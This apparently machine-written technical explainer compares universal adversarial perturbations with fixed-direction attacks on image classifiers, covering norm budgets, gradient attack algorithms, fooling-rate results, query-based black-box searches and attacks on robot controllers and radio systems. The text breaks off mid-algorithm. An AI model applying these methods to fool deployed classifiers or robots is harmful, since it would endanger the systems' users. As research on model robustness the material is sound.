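# Universal adversarial attacks along one fixed direction, compared with norm-bounded universal perturbations

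## What is a universal adversarial perturbation, and what does its norm budget allow?

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single small vector that changes a machine-learning classifier's answer on most inputs it is added to. For an image classifier, it is a faint noise pattern the size of the image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) introduced the idea and showed that such patterns exist for the leading image networks of the time. Earlier attacks had mostly computed a new perturbation for each image. *Universal Adversarial Directions* (Choi and Farnia, 2022) describes a later variant, the universal adversarial direction, which fixes only the line along which every input moves and lets the distance vary. Both attacks limit the perturbation's size, so comparing them depends on how one measures size and how well the attacker has searched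 within the limit.

### Inputs, losses and norms

A classifier f receives an image as a vector of numbers, x. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, each usually between 0 and 255, so x has 150,528 coordinates. The classifier returns a label, such as one of the 1,000 object categories in ImageNet, a large photograph collection on which researchers often test these attacks. A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) measures how poorly the output matches the correct label y. It is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one.

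Training uses the loss to adjust the network's weights. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and differentiates the loss with respect to the input image. The resulting loss gradient is a vector with one entry per image coordinate, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that coordinate's brightness value increases.

A norm measures the size of a perturbation δ as a single number. The L2, or Euclidean, norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the L∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. For δ = (3, −4), the L2 norm is 5 and the L∞ norm is 4. The two norms differ more when the change is spread over many entries. Raising 100 brightness values by 1 each gives an L2 norm of 10 but an L∞ norm of 1, while raising a single value by 10 gives 10 for both norms.

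The budget ε is the largest norm the attacker may use. For the photograph above, an L∞ budget of 10 lets every value change by up to 10 levels, and an attacker who uses all of it produces an L2 norm of about 3,880. An L2 budget of 2,000, spread evenly, allows a change of about 5 levels per value. The attacker could also use that L2 budget to change about 61 values from 0 to 255 and leave the rest untouched, which the L∞ budget forbids. There is no fixed conversion between the two budgets, and either norm only roughly measures what a person would notice.

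### Attacking one input at a time

An attacker who knows the network (the white-box setting) can look for the worst perturbation of one particular input:

maximise ℓ(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The solution δ depends on x, so each image needs its own search, which makes this a per-input attack. For a large network, attackers approximate the solution because finding it exactly is impractical. The loss is not a concave function of δ, so a search can stop at a local maximum.

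The fast gradient method (FGM) takes a single step. Close to x the loss is roughly linear, so a perturbation δ raises it by about δ·g, where g is the gradient of the loss at x. Under an L2 budget of ε, the best step has length ε and points along the gradient, δ = ε g/‖g‖₂. Under an L∞ budget of ε, the best step moves each coordinate by ε according to the sign of its gradient entry, δ = ε sign(g). For g = (3, −4) and ε = 1, the L2 step is (0.6, −0.8), with a predicted rise in loss of 5, and the L∞ step is (1, −1), with a predicted rise of 7. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the sign version in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) and took its success against a wide variety of models as evidence that neural networks respond almost linearly to small changes of input.

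Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the one long step with many short ones. The attacker uses it to increase the loss, despite the word "descent" in its name. After each step, the attacker recomputes the gradient and, if δ has left the permitted region, projects it back to the nearest point inside. The L2 projection shrinks δ to length ε, while the L∞ projection clips each coordinate to the range from −ε to ε. With a budget of ε = 2.5, the vector (3, 4) becomes (1.5, 2) under L2 and (2.5, 2.5) under L∞.

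FGM and PGD give the attacker the same freedom but differ in strength. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the one-step sign method as designed to be fast rather than optimal, and notes that taking several smaller steps, clipped to the same ε, gave better results. That improvement comes purely from better optimisation. A larger budget, or permission to pick a new vector for each input, would change what the attacker is allowed to do. The two kinds of gain are easy to confuse when a table shows only final success rates.

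### One perturbation for every input

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define a universal perturbation by two conditions. In the notation above:

1. ‖δ‖ ≤ ε
2. f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) for at least a chosen share of the inputs x that the data distribution produces

The second condition covers the whole distribution of natural images, so the vector has to work on images the attacker has never seen. Any change in the network's answer counts, regardless of the correct label. Once the attacker has δ, attacking another image takes one addition and requires no gradient or access to the network.

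This convenience has a price. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, point out that the universal attack is a more constrained version of the per-input attack, so a network that withstands every per-input perturbation of size ε also withstands every universal one of that size. In terms of the loss, the best shared vector can never raise the average by more than the best separate vectors do:

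max over δ of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ max over δᵢ of ℓ(f(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ)

The inequality holds for perfectly optimised attacks, but a badly tuned per-input attack can do worse than a well-tuned universal one. In practice, attackers have made up for using the same perturbation on every input by allowing a larger budget. Shafahi and colleagues observe that earlier universal perturbations on ImageNet used an L∞ budget of 10, whereas a per-input budget of 2 is often enough to degrade an ordinary classifier considerably.

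The 2016 algorithm starts with δ = 0 and builds the vector up from a sample of images, taken one at a time. If the current δ already changes an image's label, the algorithm skips that image. Otherwise it finds the smallest extra push, in L2 norm, that carries the already perturbed image across the classifier's decision boundary (the surface in input space where the predicted label changes). It finds this push with DeepFool, a per-input method that repeatedly approximates the classifier as linear. It then adds the push to δ and projects the sum back into the budget. After each pass through the sample, it measures the share of images whose label has changed and stops once that share reaches the target.

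For example, suppose the L2 budget is 5 and the current vector δ is (3, 0). One image needs an extra push of (0, 4) to be misclassified. The sum (3, 4) has length 5, so it is within the budget and is kept. The next image needs a further (3, 4), but the sum (6, 8) has length 10. Projection halves it, which returns δ to (3, 4), and the model still classifies that image correctly. The procedure has to compromise among pushes that do not all fit within the budget, and Shafahi and colleagues note that its outer loop is not guaranteed to converge.

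Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed their perturbations from 10,000 ImageNet training images, ten per category on average, and tested them on the 50,000 held-out validation images. They chose an L2 budget of 2,000 and an L∞ budget of 10. Each is about 4% of the corresponding average norm of a validation image, which is about 50,000 for L2 and 250 for L∞. The share of validation images that changed label was as follows:

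| Network | L2 budget 2,000 | L∞ budget 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

The ranking of the networks depends on the norm. VGG-16 is the most vulnerable of the six under L2 but the second least vulnerable under L∞, so any such percentage is unreliable without its norm and budget. The size of a perturbation doesn't fully explain its effect. On CaffeNet, random vectors with an L2 norm of 2,000 changed only 10% of the labels. The authors attributed the difference between random and universal perturbations to correlations between the decision boundaries around different images.

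With 500 images, fewer than one per category, the algorithm produced a perturbation that changed GoogLeNet's predicted label on more than 30% of validation images. Shuffling the sample into different orders produced different perturbations, which were nearly perpendicular, with normalised inner products of at most 0.1 between any two. The algorithm returns one of many perturbations that work and does not search for the smallest or the best.

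Later work has confirmed that the original method left room for improvement. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports averages over five classic networks of 82.46% for the original method and 95.92% for its own, under an L∞ budget of 10/255 (the same limit as before, with brightness rescaled to run from 0 to 1). Both methods use one fixed vector under the same limit, so the 13-point gap comes from better optimisation.

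### Maximising the average loss

Most newer methods drop the image-by-image pushes and treat the search as a single optimisation problem. Shafahi and colleagues maximise the average loss over one shared vector:

maximise (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The attacker adds the current δ to a small batch of images, averages the loss gradients, moves δ one step in the direction that increases the loss, and projects it back into the norm budget. The attacker then repeats these steps with the next batch. This is PGD with one perturbation for the whole data set, and it doesn't require running DeepFool on each image. Shafahi and colleagues report that it learns the perturbation 13 times faster than the 2016 algorithm and reduces the accuracy of several ImageNet networks to below 20%.

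The average loss is an imperfect substitute for the number of fooled images, because cross-entropy loss has no upper limit. Suppose that, on a hundred images, one perturbation gives a single image a loss of 500 and the rest a loss of zero, while a second gives every image a loss of 3. The first has the higher average, 5 against 3, although it fools only one image. Shafahi and colleagues therefore cap the loss of each image at a constant. With a cap of 10, the averages become 0.1 and 3, so maximizing the average now selects the second perturbation.

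The method used to update the perturbation strongly affects how well the attack works. Shafahi and colleagues attacked a wide residual network that classified 95.2% of test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They compared four update methods, keeping the network, the type of attack and the L∞ budget of 8 the same. Plain stochastic gradient ascent reduced accuracy to 42.56%. Adding momentum reduced it to 13.08%, the Adam optimiser to 13.30% and PGD-style normalised steps to 13.79%. Testing with plain gradient ascent alone would have overestimated the network's accuracy under universal attack by a factor of about three.

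*On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) applies the same method, projected gradient ascent on the average objective, to neural networks that recover messages from noisy transmissions. It calls the method powerful but computationally demanding, since it has to repeatedly aggregate gradients over many samples. Choi and Farnia also compare their directions with the gradient-based universal perturbation rather than the one from the 2016 algorithm.

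### Fooling rate, adversarial accuracy and transfer

The fooling rate is the share of inputs for which f(x + δ) differs from f(x). Adversarial accuracy is the share of perturbed inputs that the classifier still labels correctly. The two need not add up to 100%. For example, if a classifier labels 80 of 100 images correctly, and an attack changes its predictions on 50 of those 80 and on 10 of the other 20, making two of those 10 correct, the fooling rate is 60% and the adversarial accuracy is 32%. A weak classifier can have low accuracy under attack even if the attack changes few predictions, so the fooling rate is the better measure of the perturbation's effect.

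An attack transfers when it is built on one model and also succeeds against another. Transfer matters most in the black-box setting, which the survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) defines as one where the attacker does not know the target's parameters or architecture. In the 2016 experiments, the L∞ perturbation for VGG-19 fooled that network on 77.8% of images and the five other networks on 53.6% (GoogLeNet) to 73.5% (VGG-16, which has a similar architecture). The perturbation for GoogLeNet transferred less well, fooling the other networks on 39.2% to 46.2% of images.

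### Wi-Fi sensing and robot control

Researchers have since found universal perturbations for systems other than photograph classifiers. Wi-Fi sensing systems infer what people are doing from how their bodies distort radio signals. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, optimised one perturbation with an L2 budget of about 32% of the average signal norm. Its average success rate was 72.3% against activity-recognition models on CSI-Bench, a data set from real homes and offices, but fell to 20.5% when they also constrained the perturbation by the physics of a radio channel. In robotics, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, added a fixed pattern with an L∞ budget of 16/256 to the camera images of simulated robot arms that had learned by imitation. The attack reduced the rate at which one controller, Diffusion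 Policy, moved a soda can from one bin to another from 97% to zero. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, attacked two newer models that turn camera images and everyday-language instructions into robot movements, and cut their average success rates by 31.2 to 39.9 percentage points. They did this by placing a textured sphere of 3 cm radius in the robot's view. The sphere alters different pixels as the cameras move, so the attack is universal only in a looser sense and no single norm-bounded vector describes it.

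## What is fixed in a fixed-direction attack, and what may still vary?

A fixed-direction attack moves every input along the same straight line, but it can move one input farther than another, or the opposite way. Choi and Farnia define the line by a vector δ of length 1. The attacker adds τᵢδ to input i, where τᵢ is a number that can depend on the input and its correct label. Since δ has length 1, the L2 norm of τᵢδ is |τᵢ|, so an L2 budget of ε allows any τᵢ from −ε to ε. With δ = (0.6, 0.8) and ε = 5, the attacker could add (3, 4) to one input, (−1.5, −2) to another and nothing to a third. The attacker couldn't add (4, 3), which also has length 5 but lies on a different line.

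To find the best direction, the attacker solves

maximise (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over |τᵢ| ≤ ε of ℓ(f(xᵢ + τᵢδ), yᵢ) ] over all δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ 1

The inner maximization finds the best magnitude for each input along a given line, and the outer maximization finds the best line. In their experiments, Choi and Farnia include the budget in the vector and let τᵢ range from −1 to 1, which describes the same attack.

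### Three rules for the magnitude

If every input gets the same τ, the attacker adds the same vector to all of them, so the attack is an ordinary universal perturbation. Choi and Farnia test this shared-magnitude version as UAD-mag1. It differs from other universal perturbations only in how they compute the vector.

A looser rule lets the attacker choose whether to add the vector to each input, so τᵢ is either ε or 0. Choi and Farnia use this choice to motivate their idea. Skipping inputs whose loss the vector would lower can raise the average loss, but skipping can't raise the fooling rate of a given vector, because an untouched input keeps its predicted label. It may still lower adversarial accuracy a little. In the earlier example with an adversarial accuracy of 32%, the attack corrected the predictions for two of the 100 images, so skipping those two lowers the accuracy to 30%.

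The formal definition goes further and allows any τᵢ between −ε and ε. Choi and Farnia's histograms show that these values vary in both sign and size. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) had already used a version with a fixed length but a free sign. They counted a vector v as a universal direction if, for most inputs x, either x + v or x − v changed the label.

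*On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* uses different rules in its derivation and its experiments. It derives the attack direction from a problem in which each received signal has its own magnitude, positive or negative. In the experiments, it scales that direction to the budget and uses the result as a single attack vector for all signals. The measurements therefore show the effect of a shared magnitude, and the direction may be a poor choice for that attack because it was chosen for a problem in which the sign could vary between signals.

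Suppose two inputs have loss gradients (3, 1) and (−3, 1), and the loss is close to linear. If each input can have its own signed magnitude along a shared line, the best line is horizontal. Moving the first input right by ε and the second left by ε raises each loss by 3ε. If both inputs must move the same way along that line, one loss rises by 3ε, the other falls by 3ε, and the average doesn't change. The best shared vector points straight up and raises each loss by only ε.

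### The order of strength

If universality is a constraint on the perturbation, as *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) describes it, a fixed-direction attack keeps the constraint for the direction and drops it for the magnitude. That places it between a universal perturbation and a per-input attack. Any universal perturbation v is a fixed-direction attack with δ = v/‖v‖₂ and every τᵢ equal to ‖v‖₂. Any fixed-direction attack is in turn a per-input attack whose vectors happen to be parallel, and each of them is within the budget because |τᵢ| ≤ ε. At the same L2 budget, then,

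best average loss with a shared vector ≤ best with a fixed direction ≤ best with a separate vector for each input

In the two-input example, the three increases are ε, 3ε and about 3.16ε. The last is ε times the length of each gradient, √10.

For inputs with d coordinates, a universal perturbation has d numbers that the attacker can adjust. A fixed-direction attack on n inputs has d − 1 for the direction, whose length is fixed, plus one signed magnitude per input. A per-input attack has d for every input. With 10,000 ImageNet photographs of 150,528 coordinates each, the totals are 150,528, 160,527 and about 1.5 billion, respectively. A fixed-direction attack therefore has only slightly more adjustable numbers than a universal perturbation, but this count is a poor guide to strength because the choice of sign can decide whether an input crosses the decision boundary.

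If the optimisation is imperfect, letting the magnitude vary between inputs can lower the fooling rate. On one CIFAR-10 network, DenseNet-121, Choi and Farnia measured a fooling rate of 87.8% with a shared magnitude and 86.9% with free ones. Magnitudes chosen to change as many labels as possible along the same line would do at least as well as the shared one, so the shortfall must come from how the attacker set them, perhaps because increasing the loss doesn't always change the label.

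The order also doesn't have to hold on inputs the attacker hasn't trained on. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* compares perturbations for models that classify images of tissue. A perturbation trained for a single tissue class cut accuracy on that class from 97.37% to 1.42% on the training images, but only to 29.80% on unseen ones. One perturbation for all classes cut accuracy to 14.10% on training images and 12.27% on unseen ones. The figures cover different sets of images, but the more specialised perturbation clearly overfitted. The magnitudes in a fixed-direction attack are less prone to overfitting because the attacker sets them afresh for each input, so only the direction has to generalise.

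### A linear classifier with two classes

Letting the sign of the perturbation vary between inputs helps the attacker most in the simplest case. Suppose a classifier computes the score w·x, where w has length 1, and labels each input "positive" or "negative" by the sign of its score. Half of the inputs score +1 and half score −1. The classifier labels all of them correctly, and the attacker can add a perturbation with an L2 norm of up to 1.5.

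A shared vector v changes every score by the same amount, w·v. If v = −1.5w, the positive inputs drop from +1 to −0.5 and change label, but the negative ones drop from −1 to −2.5, further from the boundary. If v = 1.5w, only the negative inputs change label. Adding the same number to every score can't move positive scores below zero and negative scores above it, so a shared vector of any size changes the label of at most 50% of the inputs.

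With signed magnitudes along w, the attacker uses τ = −1.5 for the positive inputs and τ = 1.5 for the negative ones. The scores become −0.5 and +0.5, so every label changes. In their 2017 analysis, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state more generally that a universal direction can fool a binary linear classifier on all the data points, while a universal vector can fool it on only half of them if the classes are balanced.

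The table also gives the average logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−ys)), where s is the score and y is +1 or −1 depending on which class is correct.

| Attack | What the attacker chooses for each input | Labels changed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 0% | 0.31 |
| Shared magnitude | nothing | 50% | 0.53 |
| Apply or not | 0 or 1.5 | 50% | 0.64 |
| Free signed magnitude | −1.5 to 1.5 | 100% | 0.97 |
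| Per-input attack | any vector up to length 1.5 | 100% | 0.97 |

Letting the attack skip an input raises the loss without changing any more labels. The fooling rate doubles because the attack can choose the sign for each input. Here the fixed-direction attack matches the per-input attack because the loss gradients of all inputs lie along w, so no other direction is more useful.

The attacker has to choose the right sign for each input. Choosing signs at random would fool about half of the inputs, no more than a shared vector would. The improvement comes from knowing which side of the boundary each input is on, which is one bit of information per input.

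### More classes and curved boundaries

A linear classifier with k classes computes a score wⱼ·x for each class j and predicts the class with the highest score. Adding the same vector v to every input changes the score of class j by wⱼ·v, regardless of the input. If these changes are 2, 0 and −1 for three classes, an input with scores (3, 4, 1) moves to (5, 4, 0) and switches from the second class to the first. Every input already in the first class stays there, because its first score increases by more than the other two. For example, an input with scores (5, 4, 1) moves to (7, 4, 0).

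A shared vector never fools inputs that the classifier already assigns to the class with the largest constant. If the classifier assigns equal shares of inputs to all k classes, the fooling rate therefore can't exceed (k − 1)/k, which is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99.9% for 1,000. If the shares are unequal, the attacker does best by pushing every input towards the class with the smallest share, and the maximum fooling rate is 100% minus that share.

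Signed magnitudes remove this ceiling. The attacker moves most inputs one way, towards the class with the largest constant, and moves the inputs already in that class the other way. With a large enough budget, this changes every label, provided the direction doesn't shift all the scores equally. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) prove that if every input lies at distance 1 from its nearest boundary, some direction of length at most √(e(k − 1))/p fools all but a share p of the inputs, where e is about 2.718. For ten classes and p = 10%, this upper limit is about 49 times the distance to the boundary, but a well-chosen direction may work at a much shorter length.

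The ceiling therefore can't explain a large advantage for fixed directions on ImageNet, where it would lower a shared vector's success rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. Deep networks also aren't linear, and their curvature can make the sign of the perturbation matter much less. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, plotted the class scores of image networks against the signed distance moved along a single direction. The score of the class associated with that direction was often roughly symmetric about some point on the line, rising or falling on both sides of it. In one CIFAR-10 network, they found a striped pattern that made the network classify other images as frogs whether the pattern was added or subtracted.

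Along such a line, a frog image stays in its class whichever sign the attacker chooses, so a signed attack's success can be limited in the same way as a shared vector's. The sign may still matter at small budgets if the point of symmetry isn't at the original image. For example, if that point is at +2 and the label changes 6 units away on either side, the attacker has to move the image by +8 or −4, so a budget of 5 is enough only with the negative sign.

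Jetley and colleagues chose their directions from the curvature of the decision boundaries, so their plots are not direct evidence of how scores behave along Choi and Farnia's directions. The mixed signs in Choi and Farnia's histograms are also inconclusive, since an optimiser could return both signs even where either would have worked.

### What the attacker needs to know

Kalra and colleagues prepared their universal perturbations for robots in advance, whereas FGSM (the sign version of FGM) and PGD would have needed computationally demanding white-box access while the robot was running. An attacker who varies the magnitude τᵢ by input loses part of this advantage. The attacker can still compute the direction in advance, but has to see each input before choosing τᵢ and needs a way to find out which magnitude does harm.

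An attacker with full access to the network can easily choose the sign by computing the loss gradient g at the input and setting τᵢ to ε if δ·g is positive and to −ε if it is negative. To first order, this raises the loss by ε|δ·g|. FGM uses the same gradient to raise the loss by ε‖g‖₂, which is at least as much, so an attacker who can compute gradients during the attack has little practical reason to stay on a fixed line.

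The fixed line is more useful to an attacker who can see the inputs and query the network but can't compute its gradients. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack (2018)* describes how to measure the distance to the nearest adversarial example along a given direction using only the network's output labels. The attacker searches the line on a fine grid for an interval in which the label changes, then repeatedly halves that interval. Each halving takes one query, as *Sign-OPT (2019)* explains, so locating the boundary to within 1% of the interval takes seven queries on top of the grid search. Both attacks must also search for a good direction, which makes the total number of queries large.

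An attacker who already has δ doesn't need to search for a direction, and often doesn't need the exact distance to the decision boundary. One query gives the original label, and two more test x + εδ and x − εδ. For a linear classifier, these three queries show whether any step of up to ε along δ, in either direction, changes the label. A linear classifier assigns each class a convex region, so if both ends of the segment keep the original label, every point between them does too. In a nonlinear network, the label may change partway along the segment and then change back, so the attacker also has to test intermediate magnitudes.

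The attacker can also set the magnitudes on a surrogate, their own model that stands in for the target. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification (2025)* computes universal perturbations on a surrogate and then applies the same perturbation to every sample. With signed magnitudes, the surrogate would have to give the right sign for each new input as well as a good direction. In the two-class example, a wrong sign pushes the input further into its correct class.

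Sometimes the attacker can't see the input in time to adapt the perturbation to it. Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, consider an attacker whose transmission mixes with a legitimate signal on its way to the receiver. Their input-specific method computes a direction towards each of 11 possible modulation types, uses bisection to find the smallest step along each that changes the label, and keeps the smallest resulting perturbation. This requires the exact input, which they consider an impractical assumption. Their universal attack therefore transmits one direction at the full permitted norm every time. The sign is fixed too, because adapting it to each signal would again require knowing the input.

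### Why the L∞ norm is different

The order of strength holds in any norm, as long as δ has length 1 in that norm. However, a direction that works well under an L2 budget often leaves part of an L∞ budget unused, because the attacker can stretch the vector only until its largest coordinate reaches the limit, and the smaller coordinates stay below it. With δ = (0.6, 0.8) and an L∞ budget of 1, the longest permitted vector along δ is (0.75, 1). If the loss gradient is also (0.6, 0.8), that vector raises the loss by 1.25 to first order, while (1, 1) raises it by 1.4 within the same budget.

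A fixed direction can leave much more of the budget unused in high dimensions. For a random direction in the space of 224-by-224 colour photographs, the largest entry is typically about 4.6 times the root-mean-square entry. Scaled to an L∞ budget of 10, such a vector has an L2 norm of roughly 840, while a vector that uses the full budget in every coordinate has an L2 norm of 3,880. Attack directions aren't random, so how much they leave unused depends on how evenly they spread the change over the image.

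An attacker facing an L∞ limit would do better to search for a direction suited to that norm. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) do this with an iterative method in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*. Under L∞, the method keeps only the sign of each coordinate at every step, so every brightness value changes by exactly the limit, up or down. Choi and Farnia use L2 because it makes the best direction easy to approximate, and they warn that the computation could be intractable for other norms.

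An attacker can use the whole budget by stretching and clipping the perturbation, but this can change its direction. For example, stretching (0.6, 0.8) to (1.2, 1.6) and cutting each coordinate back to 1 gives (1, 1), which is not on the original line. If the attacker clips the perturbation for some inputs and uses smaller magnitudes for others, the perturbations point in different directions, and the attack no longer fits Choi and Farnia's definition.

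## Why can a direction be easier to optimise than a free-form perturbation?

Even under an L2 budget, an attacker who must add the same vector to every input gains nothing from the parts of the loss gradients that cancel across inputs. Let ḡ be the mean loss gradient over the inputs. A small shared vector v raises the average loss by about v·ḡ, so the best shared vector of length ε points along ḡ and raises the average loss by about ε‖ḡ‖₂. To first order, two sets of inputs with the same mean gradient have the same best universal perturbation, however much their individual gradients differ.

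### Gradients that cancel

As in the earlier two-input example, opposite entries cancel if the gradients are (0.3, 1) and (0.3, −1). Their mean is (0.3, 0), although the vertical entries are more than three times as large as the horizontal ones. With a budget of 1, the attacks compare as follows:

| Attack | Move of input 1 | Move of input 2 | Average rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best shared vector | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.3 |
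| Direction (0, 1), constant sign | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Direction (0, 1), free signs | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 1 |
| Per-input attack | (0.29, 0.96) | (0.29, −0.96) | 1.04 |

Choosing the sign separately for each input helps only if the gradients lie close to a common line. If n gradients of length 1 are all at right angles to one another, the best shared vector and the best fixed direction both raise the average loss by ε/√n. With 10,000 inputs, that is 1% of the increase from a per-input attack.

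Standard searches for universal perturbations can lose even more of the signal. *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (Liu et al., 2023) considers searches under an L∞ budget that update each coordinate using only the sign of a batch's average gradient. If an entry is −0.01 in one batch and 1.00 in the next, the two updates cancel exactly, although the second is 100 times as large. Larger batches give steadier gradients, but very large ones produced perturbations that worked less well on new images. The paper's method instead adds up the gradients of many small batches before taking the sign. It reached an average fooling rate of 95.93% on five ImageNet networks with a single shared vector, so better optimisation can recover much of the loss without giving the attacker any extra freedom.

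Gradients can also conflict within one model. In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) optimised a patch against a robot controller that computes its movements in a series of steps. The patch's success rate fell from 99.8% to 77.5% when they summed gradients over the first three steps instead of using only the first step's gradient.

### Replacing the limit with a penalty

Choi and Farnia turn the search for a direction into a standard calculation by replacing the limit |τᵢ| ≤ ε with a cost for moving far:

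maximise (1/n) Σᵢ max over τᵢ of [ℓ(f(xᵢ + τᵢδ), yᵢ) − λτᵢ²/2] over all δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ 1

The positive number λ sets the cost, and a larger λ leads to shorter moves. Choi and Farnia also assume that the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most ρ for each unit of distance. For a direction δ of length 1, write a = δ·g for the slope of the loss along the line at the original input. Smoothness then limits how far the loss can stray from a straight line:

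τa − ρτ²/2 ≤ rise in loss after moving by τ ≤ τa + ρτ²/2

Subtracting the penalty λτ²/2 leaves a parabola on each side. The lower one, τa − (λ + ρ)τ²/2, peaks at τ = a/(λ + ρ), where its height is a²/(2(λ + ρ)). If λ is greater than ρ, the upper one also has a peak, at τ = a/(λ − ρ), with height a²/(2(λ − ρ)). The best penalised gain for the input lies between the two heights:

(δ·g)²/(2(λ + ρ)) ≤ best penalised gain ≤ (δ·g)²/(2(λ − ρ))

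Choi and Farnia's Proposition 1 bounds the gain from above and below. With a slope of 1 and ρ = 1, a penalty of λ = 3 puts the gain between 0.125 and 0.25. Raising λ to 11 narrows the range to 0.042 to 0.05, but also cuts the longest move the attacker would choose from 0.5 to 0.1. The bounds are tight only when the attacker stays close to the original input.

### The top principal component

The square in these bounds removes the cancellation, because g and −g contribute the same amount. Averaged over the inputs, the squares form a quadratic expression in δ:

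(1/n) Σᵢ (δ·gᵢ)² = δᵀMδ, where M = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ

An eigenvector of M is a vector that M stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. Among vectors of length 1, δᵀMδ is largest for the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. This vector is the top principal component of the gradient matrix, whose rows are the gradients. In the two-input example, M has 0.09 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its top principal component is therefore (0, 1), which is also the best direction with free signs.

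The lower and upper bounds have the same maximiser, so the top principal component achieves at least (λ − ρ)/(λ + ρ) of the best possible penalised gain. This minimum is 50% when λ = 3ρ and about 83% when λ = 11ρ.

Principal component analysis (PCA) usually subtracts the mean from the data first, but here it does not. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), which applies uncentred PCA to changes in a language model's gradients, notes that the first component approximates the mean direction if the mean dominates. For example, gradients of (2, 1) and (2, −1) have the mean (2, 0), and their first principal component is (1, 0). The best shared vector and the best fixed direction are then the same, so choosing the sign separately for each input gives no benefit.

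This may partly explain the earlier DenseNet-121 result on CIFAR-10, where a shared magnitude fooled slightly more inputs than free magnitudes did. If the gradients had cancelled as completely as in the table above, the shared magnitude should have done badly. So either most gradients agree in sign along that direction, or the network's response at the tested distance no longer follows its gradient.

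### A smoothed loss

Many image networks don't satisfy the smoothness assumption. Their rectified linear units have a kink where they switch on, and the loss gradient can jump there, so no finite ρ covers the whole input space. The neural channel decoders in *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* raise a similar problem because they include hard operations such as taking the sign of a number.

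That paper, which Farnia co-wrote, deals with the problem by replacing the loss at an input u with a smoothed loss, the expected loss at u + V, where V is Gaussian noise with standard deviation ν in every coordinate. If the original loss always lies between 0 and C, the gradient of the smoothed loss changes by less than C/ν² per unit of distance. Doubling ν divides this limit by four, but also moves the smoothed loss further from the original loss, which the attacker wants to raise.

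The limit doesn't depend on the number of coordinates. The proof bounds the curvature of the smoothed loss along a direction using only the component of the noise along that direction, which is a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation ν however many coordinates the input has.

Let β be the smoothness constant and qᵢ the gradient of the smoothed loss at input i. Moving by α along a unit direction δ raises the smoothed loss by at least

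α(δ·qᵢ) − βα²/2

The best magnitude for this lower bound is α = δ·qᵢ/β, which guarantees a gain of (δ·qᵢ)²/(2β). The direction that maximises the average of these guaranteed gains is exactly the top principal component of the smoothed gradients. This version needs no separate penalty λ, and so no condition that λ exceed ρ, because the curvature term already penalises large magnitudes. However, PCA maximises only a lower bound on the gain, and the calculation doesn't limit α, so the best magnitude may be too large for an attacker with a small budget.

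### Two algorithms

Choi and Farnia give one algorithm for the problem with the hard limit and another for the PCA approximation. The one for the hard limit, which they call UAD-grad in their experiments, alternates between magnitudes and direction:

1. Draw a batch of inputs and give each one a starting magnitude τᵢ.
2. Update the magnitudes K times. In each update, add η₂ times the slope of the loss with respect to τᵢ, then clip τᵢ to the range from −ε to ε.
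3. Hold the magnitudes fixed, average the gradients of the loss with respect to δ, and add η₁ times this average to δ.
4. If δ is now longer than 1, scale it back to length 1, then return to step 1 with a new batch.

The gradient with respect to δ in step 3 is τᵢ times the loss gradient at the moved input, so an input with a negative magnitude contributes its gradient with the opposite sign. If the loss is linear for the two inputs in the table and δ starts at (0.6, 0.8), the slopes along δ are 0.98 and −0.62, and enough updates bring the magnitudes to 1 and −1. Step 3 then averages (0.3, 1) and −(0.3, −1), which gives (0, 1). With η₁ = 1, δ becomes (0.6, 1.8), which scales back to about (0.32, 0.95), closer to vertical than where it started.

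The same procedure fails if δ starts within about 17 degrees of the horizontal. Both slopes then have the same sign, both magnitudes reach the same limit, and the vertical entries cancel in step 3. The algorithm moves δ to the horizontal and leaves it there with a gain of 0.3, although a gain of 1 is available.

The PCA algorithm has no inner loop:

1. Draw a batch of inputs and compute each loss gradient gᵢ at the unperturbed input.
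2. Multiply each gᵢ by δ·gᵢ, average the results, and add η times this average to δ.
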